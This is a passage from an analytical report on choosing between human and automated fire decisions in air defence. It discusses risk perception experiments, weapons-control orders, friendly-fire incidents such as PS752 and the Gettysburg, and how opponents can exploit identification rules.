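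Srivastava and Sah also assume that the chance of failure does not depend on the level of automation, but they acknowledge that this may be false, since a firm that relies heavily on automation might test it less, or more. The formula is useful as a reminder to measure how many errors get past people, but designers can't yet use it to choose a level.

### Measured risk and perceived risk

When operators set the level themselves, the danger they perceive matters more than the danger an analyst would calculate. Operators can underestimate the danger, as the crew of the Stark did when they saw an armed Iraqi jet as routine traffic, or overestimate it, as the Patriot crew did in 2003 when they mistook a British Tornado for a missile heading for them.

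Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether higher stakes make people rely more or less on automation. In a 2012 study by Joseph Lyons and Charlene Stokes, 40 people chose routes for a simulated military convoy, with advice from a human and information from an automated map. When the routes were more exposed to attack, participants followed the human less, which suggests they relied more on the automated map, though they reported no change in which source they intended to rely on. But in a 2010 experiment by LeeAnn Perkins and colleagues, people trusted and used a route planner for drivers less when the roads were more hazardous.

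Shayne Loft and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2021. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with the help of an imperfect decision aid, and they could check its advice with a calculator for a small penalty. When a decision had more money at stake, they checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice, but they also reported a higher workload.

The disagreement may arise because higher stakes make people more careful when they can check the machine, and more dependent on it when they can't. In 2020, Sato, Yamani and colleagues found that trust in automation increased when high workload was combined with risk, which fits this explanation because busy people have little time to check. However, no single experiment tested the explanation, and the participants risked points, money or imaginary convoys, not their lives.

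If the explanation is right, fear would push a crew with seconds to decide to rely on the machine when they are least able to tell whether it is wrong. If the crew believed that 30 per cent of contacts were hostile when the true figure was 1 per cent, they would hand the decision to the machine. In the example above, that would more than double the cost per contact, from 0.023 to 0.050.

### Judging risk in advance

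Commanders judge some of the risk beforehand, for a whole area or period, rather than leaving it all to the crew. They issue orders that apply until they change them. American and NATO air defences use three weapons-control orders, and the right-hand column gives the assumption each one roughly implies.

| Order | When a unit may fire | What it assumes about traffic |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons free** | At anything not identified as friendly | Almost nothing unidentified is friendly |
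| **Weapons tight** | Only at contacts identified as hostile | Friendly and hostile aircraft are mixed |
| **Weapons hold** | Only in self-defence or on a direct order | Most traffic is friendly, or a mistake would be very serious |

Separate warnings indicate whether an air attack is unlikely, likely, or imminent or under way. Alert states determine how many people are on watch and how quickly weapons must be ready. Rules of engagement define what counts as a hostile act and who may authorise a response.

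These all settle in advance what to do about a contact that nobody can identify in time, which is part of what a level of automation does. They are not levels of automation themselves, because a crew can operate under "weapons free" and still approve every shot. In the arithmetic from the start of this report, firing is justified when the probability that a contact is hostile exceeds a threshold set by the two harms. "Weapons free" treats every unidentified contact as above that threshold, and "weapons tight" treats them all as below it.

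Even the most restrictive order makes an exception for self-defence, which leaves the most urgent decision to a frightened crew or to the machine. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, and the crew that shot down the Tornado fired under that rule.

Commanders in that war had unusually good information about air traffic. Iraq flew almost no aircraft, and *patriot plane postmortem* (2003) quoted Philip Coyle, a former director of testing at the Pentagon, as saying that "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British". Any misclassified aircraft would therefore almost certainly be friendly, although crews could not tell from this whether a particular track was an aircraft or a missile. The automatic protocol did not use this information.

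### When the traffic changes

Iran's military said it had made a more detailed assessment before its forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 in January 2020. It said it had rated the risk of mistaking a civil aircraft for a threat as "low" for flights leaving Tehran's main international airport and "very high" for flights crossing the border with Iraq. The Canadian Forensic Team's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* reports that departing flights also needed military approval, but it could not corroborate that the assessment took place as Iran described.

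According to a statement by the Prime Minister of Canada, air defences were on high alert near the airport while the airspace stayed open. These decisions worked against each other, because the alert prepared air defence crews to expect missiles while the open airspace ensured that nearly everything they saw was an airliner. Eight other aircraft left Tehran before flight 752, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021). Their safe departures might have seemed to confirm the low risk rating. But eight safe departures in a row would not be surprising even if the chance of a shootdown were as high as 30 per cent per flight, so they were almost no evidence that the rating was right.

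The mix of hostile and friendly contacts can also change within minutes. Suppose a warship under attack is tracking four missiles and four friendly jets, so half of its contacts are hostile. Half an hour later, 20 jets are returning from a strike and one missile is still in the air, so about 5 per cent are hostile. If missing a missile and shooting down a friendly jet are equally bad, the better choice has switched from the machine to the human. The ship's alert state has probably not changed, and the crew may be more nervous than before.

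Something like this happened around the Gettysburg. The jet it destroyed was one of a wave returning from a strike on Yemen, according to The Washington Times (2025). TWZ reported that the Houthi volley had come early, so the enemy influenced when hostile and friendly traffic overlapped. The Navy's summary, reprinted by Seawaves, attributed the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup aboard the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group, so the changing mix of traffic was not the whole explanation.

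*Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem*, an Aktuálně.cz article relaying the Wall Street Journal's sources, reports that forces in Kuwait were on high alert in 2026 after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers, and that the airspace was crowded with aircraft, missiles and drones when the three American F-15Es arrived. Although a pilot reportedly fired rather than an automatic weapon, the case suggests that an alert can make people more willing to fire while the share of friendly traffic stays high.

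### When an opponent knows the rule

Any measure of risk that depends on behaviour gives an enemy a reason to change that behaviour. If a ship treats slow aircraft on a certain route as friendly, an attacker can fly slowly along that route. Because aircraft returning to Britain across the North Sea were normally friendly, German night fighters followed British bombers home on the night of 3 March 1945 and shot down more than 20 of them near the bombers' bases.

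An opponent can also push the estimate the other way. A few cheap drones might be enough to raise the alert state, and with it the level of automation, just as friendly aircraft are due back. *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* (Vuletić, 2026) describes how an enemy might provoke a defensive reaction by slightly distorting the data that reaches a detection system. The article is conceptual and has no data on how often this would work. But the possibility means that *p* depends partly on the rule for setting the automation level. Even if a navy measured *p* perfectly last month, *p* could have changed since then because the enemy learned where the threshold was.

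### Can a coarse rule be good enough?

Supporters of simple orders can reply that nobody needs to know the risk precisely. In the example with equal costs, choosing wrongly when the hostile share is 8 or 12 per cent loses less than 0.01 per contact, because the machine and the human perform almost equally well near the break-even point. A mistake causes a large loss only when the estimate is far off.

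Many real situations are also far from the break-even share of hostile contacts. Changing the relative harm of a miss and a false fire by a factor of 100 moved that share from 1.1 to 52 per cent. People at both ends of that range would choose the human on a quiet night, when 0.02 per cent of contacts are hostile, and the machine in a raid, when 60 per cent are. They would disagree about the returning jets, where the share is 5 per cent.

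A margin can absorb some of the error in the estimate. If estimates of the hostile share may be three times too high, a commander could allow automatic fire only when the estimate exceeds 30 per cent, so that the true share is at least 10 per cent. But the hurried human would then keep some decisions the machine would make better. At a true share of 30 per cent, this adds about 0.06 to the expected loss per contact. Many people would accept this for a weapon that might destroy an airliner, but the margin would leave a crew facing a real attack at higher risk of being hit.

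Commanders can also change the traffic instead of measuring it. Closing the airspace over Tehran would have removed the airliners. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, routes on which air defences expect friendly aircraft. Neither measure requires a crew to infer anyone's intent from a radar track. An enemy may use a corridor, as the German night fighters did in effect, so commanders have to change its position and timing, and somebody still has to watch it. Closing airspace protects airliners only if it happens before the alert begins.

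These measures work best when they track events that commanders already know about. A carrier group knows when its own jets will return, and could restrict automatic fire before they appear on radar. Sharing a flight schedule is far easier than estimating a stranger's intent in 58 seconds, but it helps only if the schedule reaches the people and machines that may fire. The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning that day's strikes, and investigators in Kuwait were checking whether local forces knew the American jets' planned routes.
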